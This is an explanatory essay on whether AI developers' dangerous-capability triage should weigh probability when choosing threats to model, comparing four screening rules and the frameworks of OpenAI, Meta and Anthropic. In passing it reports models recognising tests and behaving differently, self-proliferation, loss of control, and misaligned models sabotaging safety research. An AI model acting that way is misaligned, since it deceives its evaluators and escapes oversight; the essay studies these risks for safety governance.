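# Should dangerous capability triage set probability aside when choosing which threats to model?

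## What dangerous capability triage is and where the question arises

Dangerous capability triage is the early step at which an AI developer or a regulator picks, from all the ways an advanced AI model might contribute to mass harm, the few that will get detailed study. Triage is necessary because a safety team can think of far more catastrophes than its analysts can study. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), its public database holds over 1,600 AI risks extracted from 65 published frameworks. A single entry in such a list can cover hundreds of specific cases. The worked example in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has 560 combinations of attacker type, target type and means of attack.

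No team models 560 attacks in detail, let alone the equivalent for every other kind of harm, so teams have to choose which scenarios to model. But participants in the expert workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) pointed out that if the chosen scenarios cover only a fraction of what could go wrong, the total risk estimate will be too low, and that many current estimates may in effect be lower bounds.

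### Dangerous capabilities and threat scenarios

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could enable large-scale harm, either because someone misuses the model or because the model acts against its developer's intentions. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) gives an early list of nine, including cyber-offence, persuasion, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning and self-proliferation (a model's ability to escape its developer's systems and keep copies of itself running elsewhere). The paper addresses harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption as grave as a war between states.

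Several of these abilities are useful to almost anyone, such as the ability to plan a long project like a kitchen renovation. Whether an ability counts as dangerous depends on a threat model, an account of how it would lead to harm. This is why *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, starts from the premise that nobody can define "dangerous capability" without one. A team doing capability triage is therefore sorting threats.

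A threat scenario describes a sequence of events in which an AI model contributes to a specific harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) outlines one involving ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A moderately resourced criminal group targets small and medium-sized firms, using AI to harvest email addresses, generate the malware and write convincing phishing messages. AI reduces the skill and time each step takes, so attacks become more frequent and more of them succeed.

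Threat modelling means spelling out, step by step, who acts in such a scenario, which capabilities they need, what stands in their way and how much harm follows. The term came from cybersecurity, where it means finding the threats to a computer system. In AI safety, as Ziosi and colleagues note, it often means tracing the threats that an AI system poses to everyone else, and that is the sense relevant to triage. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reserves "threat modelling" for cases with an adversary who intends the harm. It calls the wider activity "risk modelling", which is also the term in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers use "threat modelling" for accidents as well.

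### From a list of threats to a decision

The work runs roughly in this order: list threats, choose among them, model the chosen ones, test the AI model, estimate the risk, and decide on safeguards. Organisations divide the steps differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes risk management as a cycle that repeats throughout an AI model's life.

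Analysts can list threats by starting with a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon or a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and asking how AI could help cause it. They can also start with what a model can do and work forward to possible harms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of practice among the large AI developers that belong to the Forum, recommends combining the two approaches. Past incidents are a limited guide. Many public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that the events in them may be the ones that drew the most attention, which are not necessarily the most probable or severe.

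The next step, triage proper, is choosing which threats to model. The Forum describes this as preliminary investigations and expert consultations to find the severe risks "worth deeper examination", but gives little detail on how a team ranks them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* is more explicit. Its modellers favour scenarios that have been common in the past, scenarios in which a language model's abilities should make the most difference, and scenarios that were impossible before such models existed. Favouring scenarios that have been common is already a judgement about likelihood, so probability can easily enter at this step without anyone deciding that it should.

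Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the documents in which twelve AI companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Nine monitored only two to four areas of risk, and most gave no reason for leaving others out. Common choices include help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

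A threat that passes triage gets a full threat model, which takes a lot of work. The Forum lists methods such as forecasting studies, expert surveys, workshops with specialists in fields such as biosecurity, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies. The aim is to describe a scenario in enough detail to identify the tasks an attacker must complete, the model capabilities that would help, and the other tools the attacker would need.

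Testers use that scenario to decide what to measure. For the ransomware group, they would want to know whether the model can write working malware and how convincing its phishing messages are. Some dangerous capability evaluations are sets of questions about hazardous knowledge. In others, specialists try to get harmful help from the model, or the model attempts a realistic task on its own. The results can be misleading because testers may give a model fewer attempts or poorer tools than a determined user would. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. Even a flawless test would establish only what the model can do. Touzet and colleagues point out that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks in themselves, so a test score can inform a risk estimate but cannot replace it.

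A developer can't say how large the risk is without some answer to questions about the world outside the model: how many criminal groups would try, how often they would succeed with and without AI help, and what their victims would lose.

The last step is the decision. Shevlane and colleagues considered three kinds: whether to train a model, whether and how to deploy it, and how tightly to secure it. Many developers now make part of this decision in advance through if-then commitments. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer strengthens security, restricts deployment and monitors use in real time. The Forum distinguishes two thresholds. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer assesses it more closely and strengthens safeguards. The developer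 then uses a separate deployment threshold to determine whether those safeguards are good enough for release.

### What a threat loses when it fails triage

A threat that a team sets aside at the choosing step is left out of every later step. Nobody writes an evaluation or sets a threshold for it, so a new model may acquire the relevant ability unnoticed, and no test result can trigger a response. If the ability does turn up, the developer has to devise safeguards on the spot, perhaps with the model already in use. Until then, the absence of bad results can seem reassuring. Bengio and colleagues, discussing attempts to find a model's weaknesses by attacking it, caution that failing to identify a risk does not mean the risk is low.

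Threats excluded at triage may still be covered elsewhere or added later. Many developers run broader risk policies alongside their catastrophe frameworks, and general measures such as usage monitoring can catch some harms that nobody modelled. Several companies also widened their frameworks in 2025, adding harmful manipulation, misalignment, and models that replicate and adapt on their own. But something has to prompt a company to reconsider an excluded threat, and the companies commit to little that would. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on commitments to search for previously unknown kinds of risk, no company scored above 10%.

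Wrongly excluding a threat is therefore worse in one respect than wrongly including one, because the team may get no sign of its mistake. If it studies a threat that turns out not to be real, it wastes effort but discovers the error in the course of the work.

### Risk, severity and the tail

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. So does ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many international product safety standards. Severity is how much harm follows if the scenario happens. Touzet and colleagues also cite a fuller definition from the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 described a risk as a triplet of scenario, likelihood and consequences. The scenario has to come first, because one cannot put a probability on an event that nobody has described. When threats are being chosen for modeling, these descriptions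 are still rough, so any probability attached to them will be rough too.

The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss, or average harm per year.

| | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Chance of at least one event in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat A | 1 in 10 | 100 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| Threat B | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | about 0.1% |

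The two threats have the same expected loss but differ in almost every other way. A society living with threat A would suffer a disaster every decade or so, keep records, and learn which precautions work. Threat B would probably never happen in anyone's lifetime, but if it did, it would kill a million people, with no earlier case to learn from. People could not even use records to determine how likely it is. A century without an event is almost equally likely whether the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000, although the higher chance would mean 100 expected deaths a year instead of 10. A team that discards very rare threats would study A and drop B, while a team that considers only severity would start with B and might never reach A.

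Threat B is in the tail, the rare and very severe end of the range of possible outcomes. Real threats seldom have a single possible death toll. The same cyberattack might close a hospital for an afternoon or black out a region for weeks, so a fuller description assigns probabilities to many levels of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in repeated rounds, in which 272 experts in 37 countries estimated a probability distribution of harm severity over five years for each AI risk. The study included probability in priority-setting from the start, but for broad risks rather than particular threat scenarios.

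### The question

The dispute is only about how a team should choose which threats to model in full. It could go by severity alone, or it could also weigh how likely each threat seems at that point. On the severity-only view, the team asks how bad each scenario would be if it happened, models the worst ones, and then uses those threat models to estimate how likely each scenario is.

Nobody proposes to ignore probability in the final decision. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the primary goal of risk assessment is to understand both the severity and the likelihood of a potential harm, and the results bear on whether developers can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars. Touzet and colleagues hold that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. Ziosi and colleagues observe that, in practice, developers mostly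 set their thresholds in terms of capabilities, as a proxy for risk, and seldom state a probability of harm. That is a weakness in how developers reach the final decision, but it leaves open whether they should consider probability when first choosing which threats to model.

A team that sets probability aside can still ask for a plausible route from the model to the harm. The Frontier Model Forum asks for one, while adding that a risk "can be credible even if it's unlikely to occur". Screening rules differ mainly in how much judgement about probability such requirements involve. Shevlane and colleagues use similar reasoning at a later stage, when a model already exists. They would treat it as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, without first asking how probable either is.

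Screening out improbable threats may exclude a rare event that could do more harm than all the more common ones combined. But a team that ignores probability may assign its few analysts to threats that were never going to happen. And if the team considers only severity, it may end up studying the scenarios that are easiest to picture, however implausible.

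## Four rules for choosing threats, and what each does with probability

To put any of these views into practice, a team needs a rule it can apply to one scenario at a time. Four simple rules cover most of the options. They use up to three facts about a scenario: how many people it would kill, how likely it is in a given year, and whether anyone can explain how the AI model would bring it about.

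1. The severity-only rule: study a scenario if it would kill at least 1,000 people.
2. The pathway rule: study a scenario if it would kill at least 1,000 people and someone can state how the model would lead to those deaths.
3. The probability-floor rule: study a scenario if it would kill at least 1,000 people and has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year.
4. The expected-loss rule: study a scenario if its yearly probability multiplied by its death toll comes to at least 10 deaths a year.

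The 1,000-death threshold is a severity floor, the smallest harm that qualifies a scenario for study. The requirement to state how the model would cause the harm is a causal-pathway test, and the 1-in-10,000 threshold is a probability floor. The numbers are illustrative, and a real team might count economic damage as well as deaths.

Only the expected-loss rule has no severity floor. It uses a calculation that risk managers normally make later, when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes that developers commit to a maximum level of risk, preferably expressed as probability multiplied by severity per unit of time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also favours limits that combine likelihood and severity, but argues that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for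 such limits to determine deployment decisions on their own. A team that applies the expected-loss rule at triage has to make the same kind of estimate with less information.

### Where the rules disagree

The six scenarios below are invented. Their death tolls and probabilities show how the rules behave and are not estimates of any real threat.

| Scenario | Deaths if it happens | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year | Severity-only | Pathway | Probability floor | Expected loss |
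|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 1 in 100 | 50 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| B | 300 | 1 in 5 | 60 | drop | drop | drop | keep |
| C | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | keep | keep | drop | keep |
| D | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | keep | keep | keep | drop |
| E | 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 | keep | keep | drop | drop |
| F | 1 million | no estimate | unknown | keep | drop | drop | drop |

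Someone can state a causal pathway for every scenario except F. Only A survives all four rules.

Scenario B would kill more people in an average year than A, and it will more likely than not happen within four years. Every rule with a severity floor still excludes it, because no single event kills 1,000 people. A team set up to prevent catastrophes may accept this and leave harms of B's size to ordinary product safety and policing, which is reasonable if somebody is actually dealing with them.

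Scenario C has by far the largest expected loss, twenty times that of A, but the probability floor excludes it before anyone calculates expected loss. Once a scenario clears the severity floor, its severity makes no further difference under the probability-floor rule, so a threat to 1,000 people and a threat to everyone alive are treated the same if each has a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year.

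The probability-floor rule makes the opposite error with D. It selects D because D clears both floors, although D would average only two deaths a year, below the expected-loss cutoff of 10. A scenario exactly at both floors would average 0.1 deaths a year, a hundredth of that cutoff. A team using the probability-floor rule would therefore study D and ignore C, although C's expected loss is 500 times larger.

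Scenario E would kill a billion people, but its chance of happening each year is 1 in a billion, so it averages one death a year. It passes the pathway rule, which checks whether the causal steps connect, not how likely each one is. The expected-loss rule drops E, but would keep it if the chance were 1 in 100 million. The decision under that rule therefore depends on telling two tiny probabilities apart, which may be impossible.

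F is a warning without a mechanism, such as a claim that AI systems could cause a famine that kills a million people, with no explanation of how. The severity-only rule keeps F because the claimed death toll is high, though without a pathway the toll is as much a guess as any probability would be. The pathway rule drops F. The other two rules need a probability, and the table counts the lack of one as failing both.

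That last choice is only a convention, since having no estimate is different from estimating zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* surveys models of belief that do not require a person's uncertainty to be expressed as a single number. An analyst could, for example, give F a range from zero to 1 in 1,000. Its expected loss would then be between zero and 1,000 deaths a year, so a cutoff of 10 would not determine whether to model F.

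Real procedures differ over cases like F. Campos and colleagues would let a developer exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, so a lack of evidence would favour keeping it. By contrast, a description of the British government's national risk assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), lists "not enough evidence to be able to assess it" among what appear to be grounds for leaving a risk out.

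The results also depend on how finely a team divides its scenarios. Suppose it splits A into 560 equally likely variants, the number of attack combinations in the worked example from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Each variant would have a chance of about 1 in 56,000 a year and an expected loss of about 0.09 deaths. The probability-floor and expected-loss rules would drop every variant, even though together they make up scenario A. The severity floor would keep them all, because each still kills 5,000 people. But a team can get around a severity floor by combining harms. If it counted B's likely harm over twenty years as one scenario, the toll would be about 1,200 deaths and B would qualify.

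### What "plausible" means

The pathway rule and the probability-floor rule are easy to tell apart in theory, but people who write screening criteria often ask for "plausible" scenarios, which can mean either rule. "Plausible" also has several near-synonyms with different meanings.

A harm is possible if nothing known rules it out. This excludes very little: E is possible, and F may be too.

A harm is foreseeable if a competent developer could have anticipated it, so foreseeability depends on what the developer knows as well as on how likely the harm is. Ziosi and colleagues want developers to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but they report that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. In practice, what a developer foresees therefore depends partly on how hard it has looked for misuse.

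A harm is credible if there is good enough reason to take it seriously. The reason can be a sound argument or a trustworthy source, which is why the Frontier Model Forum can call an unlikely risk credible.

"Probable" is the only one of these words that is directly about odds. In everyday speech it means more likely than not. By that standard, none of the six scenarios is probable in any one year, since even B has only a 20% chance.

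Risk analysts can define such words with numbers. *Use of Appendix A Risk Index Methodology*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), does this for accidents at plants that handle nuclear material. A chain of events is "not unlikely" if its chance is above 1 in 10,000 a year, "unlikely" between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and "highly unlikely" below that. The NRC treats these figures as rough orders of magnitude. Even so, A, B and D are clearly "not unlikely", E is clearly "highly unlikely", and C is on the border between "unlikely" and "highly unlikely".

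"Plausible" usually comes with no number, and its definitions vary. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) applies it to scenarios with enough evidence to count as "occurrable". Other researchers require a scenario to fit with what has happened before, which is a harder test to pass when the technology is new. Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022), in *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, reviewed the uses of the word and concluded that it combines a judgement of how likely something is with a judgement of how good the knowledge behind that estimate is.

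OpenAI's safety framework, for example, treats plausibility as a separate test. It requires a "plausible threat model" for severe harm and an identifiable causal pathway. Stelling and colleagues took "plausible" to mean only a probability above zero. On that reading C and E both qualify, because someone can explain how they would happen.

The British government uses the word more like a probability floor. Its planners prepare for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". The guide gives no number for "highly unlikely". In its scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown disease, half the population falls ill, although the guide acknowledges that the true share could be higher.

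The British planners apply this filter to individual versions of a risk, so they keep the pandemic on the register but leave its most extreme forms out of the scenario. An AI team that did the same might keep "AI-assisted biological attack" on its list but model only a version with thousands of deaths. The list would look complete even though the team had not modelled the version most like C.

A single procedure can use both meanings. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* filters its combinations of attacker, target and method by plausibility, removing those that are "uncommon or unrealistic". An unrealistic combination may be one that makes no sense, such as an attacker with no use for the target. An uncommon one makes sense but happens rarely, so removing it amounts to a probability floor.

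Some experimental evidence suggests that people blur the two ideas. For *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) recruited 264 people online and showed them diagrams of the causes behind COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the UK. Participants saw a recent figure for each, then gave a high and a low value for a later date. One group had to give "surprising" values, another "plausible" and a third "probable".

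On both topics, the "surprising" group gave the widest ranges. The "plausible" and "probable" groups did not differ significantly on COVID-19 deaths. On house prices the "plausible" range was wider overall, but only slightly, and the gap depended on the diagram:

| Average gap between high and low house prices | Simple diagram | Complex diagram |
|---|---|---|
| "Surprising" | £174,000 | £213,000 |
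| "Plausible" | £100,000 | £83,000 |
| "Probable" | £66,000 | £85,000 |

In a questionnaire afterwards, people in the "plausible" group did distinguish a coherent, compelling story from a likely one. They may have understood the difference without acting on it when choosing numbers. The participants were not risk specialists, and they were picking values rather than screening threats, so the result applies only loosely to AI triage. Still, it gives a team reason to doubt that asking its analysts for "plausible" scenarios will bring in ones they consider improbable.

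Glette-Iversen and colleagues recommend stating the two parts of plausibility separately, as a rough probability range and a judgement of how strong the supporting knowledge is. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, argue that planners need not choose between plausibility and probability and can combine them in various ways. For triage, the simplest remedy is to avoid the word "plausibility" and state what the team wants, whether that is a causal pathway or a specific minimum probability.

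### Breaking probability into factors

So far each scenario has had a single probability, but several things have to go wrong before an AI model contributes to mass deaths. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* quotes a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues with three factors: the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm follows if they do. It helps to split the last factor in two, because an attack can succeed without reaching its full scale:

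P(harm) = P(capability) × P(attempt, given the capability) × P(success, given an attempt) × P(full scale, given success)

All but the first are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one event given that others have happened. The next table gives invented factors that produce the yearly chances of C and D.

| Factor | Scenario C | Scenario D |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the capability | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
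| Someone attempts the harm | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| The attempt succeeds | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |
| The harm reaches full scale | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 |
| All four together | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The same breakdown works when the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. The model then makes the attempt, and its success depends on whether the developer's monitoring and security measures stop it.

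A team can set aside one of these factors and keep the others. Shevlane and colleagues assume misuse or misalignment when they judge a model, which in effect sets the chance of an attempt to 1. If a triage team did this for scenario C, the remaining factors would multiply to 1 in 1,000. That is above a floor of 1 in 10,000, so the team would keep C, which the ordinary probability floor removes. If the team instead assumed only that the model has the capability, C would rise to 1 in 50,000 and still fall below the 1 in 10,000 floor.

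A team has practical reasons to treat the factors differently. Later tests are meant to show whether the model has the capability, so the team can assume for now that it does. The chance of an attempt depends on the intentions of strangers, which can change quickly. Whether an attempt would succeed depends more on technical obstacles that specialists can study directly, such as the difficulty of growing a pathogen or breaking into a control system. Someone who proposes to "set probability aside" may therefore mean only the chance of an attempt.

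Once a team assumes that an attempt happens, though, its result is no longer a chance per year. The NRC says analysts often assume, for simplicity and caution, that the first event in an accident happens, and warns them not to confuse this with assuming it happens once a year. In one of its examples, workers sample a solution before transferring it to a tank, and this safeguard fails 1 time in 100. It fails about once a decade if they process 10 batches a year, but about once a year if they process 100.

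The number of attempts matters just as much for AI misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* replaces the single probability of an attempt with the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. A 1 in 100 success rate might be tolerable for an attack that takes a laboratory and two years of work, but it means several successes a year for an attack that a criminal can launch from a laptop every day.

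The chance of reaching full scale is the easiest factor to forget. In scenario D, the chance that someone attempts an attack and at least partly succeeds is 1 in 200. Multiplying that by the full toll of 2,000 deaths gives an expected loss of 10 a year, just enough to pass the expected-loss rule. The correct figure for the full-scale event is 2 a year. Smaller successful attacks would also kill people, but they should be counted with their own, lower death tolls.

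A team also has to decide whether to measure all the risk from a type of attack or only the risk AI adds. Koessler and colleagues give an example of the second approach, a limit on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Suppose an attack that kills 5,000 people has a 1% chance each year without the model and a 1.1% chance with it. The total expected loss is 55 deaths a year, but the model accounts for only 5 of them. The threat passes the expected-loss rule only if the team counts the total.

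### Postponing probability and discarding it

A team that uses the severity-only rule or the pathway rule can postpone estimating probability until it has the full threat model. If it never makes the estimate, it discards probability, and C and E would receive the same safeguards even though C's expected loss is a thousand times larger.

The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) partly postpones the question of probability. Its analysts first discount "extreme or implausible variations" of a health hazard and draft a worst-case scenario from what remains. They then assess the scenario's impact and its likelihood within five years. A rougher judgement about likelihood may therefore have shaped the scenario before the formal estimate was made.

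One reason to wait is that a written-out scenario shows how each event affects the chance of the next, as Touzet and colleagues explain. Writing one out for C would replace a single guess of 1 in 100,000 with four questions that different specialists could answer.

Touzet and colleagues also want teams, when they begin quantifying scenarios, to start with those likely to contribute most to the overall risk. Teams would therefore consider likelihood after working out how the harms could happen but before quantifying all of them.

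Campos and colleagues give probability a different role depending on the decision. They require scientific agreement before developers exclude a whole category of known risk. But when developers choose among scenarios to guide their testing and safeguards, they want them to favour the "most severe and probable" harms. A team could not drop biological attacks merely because its own analysts thought them unlikely, but it could model a common kind of attack ahead of a rare one.

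Postponing the probability estimate only works if someone makes it later. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI develops its threat models after deciding which categories of capability to track, and provides minimal detail on how it determines their severity and probability. An outsider reading its framework therefore can't easily tell whether the company has postponed estimating probability or decided not to do it.

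## How AI developers choose which threats to model

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all publish their criteria for choosing which catastrophic threats to model. OpenAI and Meta set requirements that a threat has to meet, and none of them is a minimum probability. From the start, Anthropic weighs likelihood together with damage. Yet when OpenAI and Meta explain why they left a threat out, they usually say that they can't yet test for it, which has little to do with severity or probability.

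The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy on severe risks. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

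Meta published the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026. Anthropic has a general policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and a series of reports that assess its models. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July. The first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, contains the company's criteria for choosing threats.

| Framework | Severity floor | Causal pathway | Probability at triage | Other tests | Closest rule |
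|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Required | No minimum | Measurable; net new; instantaneous or irremediable | Pathway |
| OpenAI, Governance | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Not spelled out; risk must be "foreseeable and material" | No minimum | None listed | Pathway, loosely |
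| Meta | "Large scale, devastating" harm, with no number | Required, with a scenario Meta can simulate | No minimum | Net new; instantaneous or irremediable | Pathway |
| Anthropic | Most severe potential harms, with no number | Clear role for AI | Weighed with damage | Fit with history; lack of early warning; usefulness against other threats | Expected loss, with no cutoff |

### OpenAI's five criteria

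Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI keeps two lists of dangerous capabilities. It tests every covered model for those on the first list, the Tracked Categories, and prepares safeguards against them. The second list, the Research Categories, holds capabilities that it is still working out how to assess. A capability goes on the tracked list only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

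1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway by which advanced AI would enable severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm reaches the floor shown in the table.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without advanced AI. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if AI changes its scale, its cost or the kind of attacker who could manage it.
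5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure would prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

In 2025 OpenAI judged that three areas met its criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself.

Nothing in the list refers to likelihood, but OpenAI does consider it elsewhere. Before it applies the criteria, it makes a "holistic risk assessment" of whether a capability presents a "real risk" of severe harm. It doesn't define "real", so this assessment could include an unrecorded judgement about probability.

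OpenAI also considers likelihood when it sets its capability thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats. The risk OpenAI associates with this threshold is a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of terrorist attacks. Before deploying a model, the company evaluates how likely severe harm is with its safeguards in place. This suggests that, on paper, OpenAI postpones its main probability estimate, rather than discarding it, until it has a particular model to deploy.

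OpenAI also considers severity when deciding what to do first within a category. It prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because a biological attack could do more harm, and research on nuclear weapons over radiological ones for the same reason.

The Governance Framework's floor is much lower and follows legal definitions. The framework covers "foreseeable and material" risks. OpenAI doesn't explain "material", which could refer to the size of the harm, the model's contribution to it or the chance that it happens.

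After choosing its risk categories, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Where it can, it expresses the result as a risk tier, which describes what a model is able to do. A model in the second cyber tier gives small organisations substantial help, perhaps by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The tiers don't include estimates of how many groups would try or how often they would succeed, so readers can't use them to work out the chance of harm per year or to compare a tier 2 cyber risk with a tier 2 biological one.

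### Meta works back from the catastrophe

Meta begins with the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. For each one, it works out threat scenarios that could lead to it, identifies the model capabilities that would help, and tests for those capabilities. It starts with outcomes because they change less than AI models' capabilities do.

OpenAI acknowledges that it drew on an earlier version of Meta's framework, and the two companies' criteria are nearly the same. Meta has four criteria, with no separate one for measurability. Its definition of "plausible" has much the same effect, because it requires a causal pathway and at least one threat scenario along that pathway that Meta can simulate.

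Meta's severity floor is less clear because it has no number. It requires "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects, but one of Meta's cyber scenarios is a break-in that causes "significant financial loss", for example by holding a company to ransom or stealing its critical intellectual property. It is unclear why such a break-in is devastating enough to qualify. A severity floor needs a figure to work, even though it is supposed to be the easy part of triage because it avoids guesses about likelihood.

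Loss of control is hard to fit into a method that begins with outcomes. Meta uses the term for a situation in which people lose, and can't feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world. Meta accepts that many of the resulting harms may not be reasonably foreseeable, so it treats the failure of a control as the outcome, rather than the harms that follow. Its framework currently covers two such failures: losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor it in operation.

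Meta justifies stopping there by assuming that catastrophic harm would eventually follow a loss of control. In effect, it sets the probability of catastrophe given a loss of control to 1. It argues that nobody can realistically expect an AI system that has escaped control always to perform as intended. That is a good reason to expect malfunctions, but a malfunction need not be a catastrophe, so the argument doesn't justify a probability of 1.

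The assumption makes the threat testable. Meta can check whether a model can complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or pursue a competing side task while still doing its main task well. A model that passes one of these checks goes on to harder and more realistic tests. Meta would have nothing comparable to measure if it first had to describe the final catastrophe.

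Unusually, Meta also treats the lack of a probability estimate as a reason for caution. It assigns its highest risk level, "critical", to a model that would uniquely enable a threat scenario if Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. These risks include "novel catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize or bound". Under a strict probability floor or expected-loss rule, developers could drop a threat because they lacked an estimate.

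The provision applies when Meta assesses a model, after triage, so it does little about a threat that nobody has turned into a scenario. At the critical level, the 2026 version of the framework replaced the 2025 version's "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations". Meta may now continue developing the model if it completes its risk assessments and validates safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

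### Anthropic weighs damage by likelihood

Anthropic's policy requires every Risk Report to state how the company chose its threats. The policy also fixes a minimum list, so a report can add threats but can't drop any of these four:

- production of known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- production of novel chemical or biological weapons
- misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, where they could sabotage an organisation's work
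- automated research and development in fields where rapid progress could upset international security.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic gives as its first criterion a combination of high potential damage and high likelihood. It relates this to "expected" damages, which it defines as the probability of each potential harm times the size of that harm, added up over all the potential harms:

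Expected damages = (p₁ × d₁) + (p₂ × d₂) + (p₃ × d₃) + ...

When a threat has several possible death tolls, its expected loss is the sum of each toll multiplied by its probability. Suppose an attack has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 1,000 people and a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million. The first contributes 10 expected deaths a year and the second contributes 100, for a total of 110. An analyst who considered only the more likely outcome would miss most of the expected loss.

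Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of this kind and sometimes reasons informally instead. Its report gives no cutoff, so outsiders can't tell which threats it would exclude.

Sabotage by an AI model inside an AI company might not kill anyone directly, but it could make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by distorting safety research. Anthropic prioritises sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50% in relative terms, such as from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Because the increase is half the original chance, Anthropic reckons that the expected harm is about half that of the catastrophe itself.

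That comparison assumes that the sabotage has already happened. To get the expected loss from the threat, Anthropic would also have to multiply by the chance of sabotage, but it gives no number for this. It says only that it considers the impact "at least plausible" if models are roughly as capable as its own human research scientists. So even Anthropic, which includes likelihood in its first criterion, assumed the capability and described the rest of the probability only in words.

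Anthropic also gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. This exception matters because the record contains few examples of the worst attacks. Anthropic's policy identifies scarce human expertise as the main barrier to novel biological weapons at present, and a capable model might supply that expertise. OpenAI, by contrast, regards earlier deployments as an important source of information but warns that harms that have never occurred may still need significant safeguards.

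Anthropic also considers two factors unrelated to damage or likelihood: whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether people would get early warning of a threat and have time to respond. A threat that gives no warning gets more attention because the company would have to prevent it in advance.

This flexible approach let Anthropic keep a threat that it found very hard to estimate, the danger from novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls this danger "inherently uncertain" and rates it as low, but with substantial uncertainty. A strict expected-loss rule might have required a numerical estimate before the study began.

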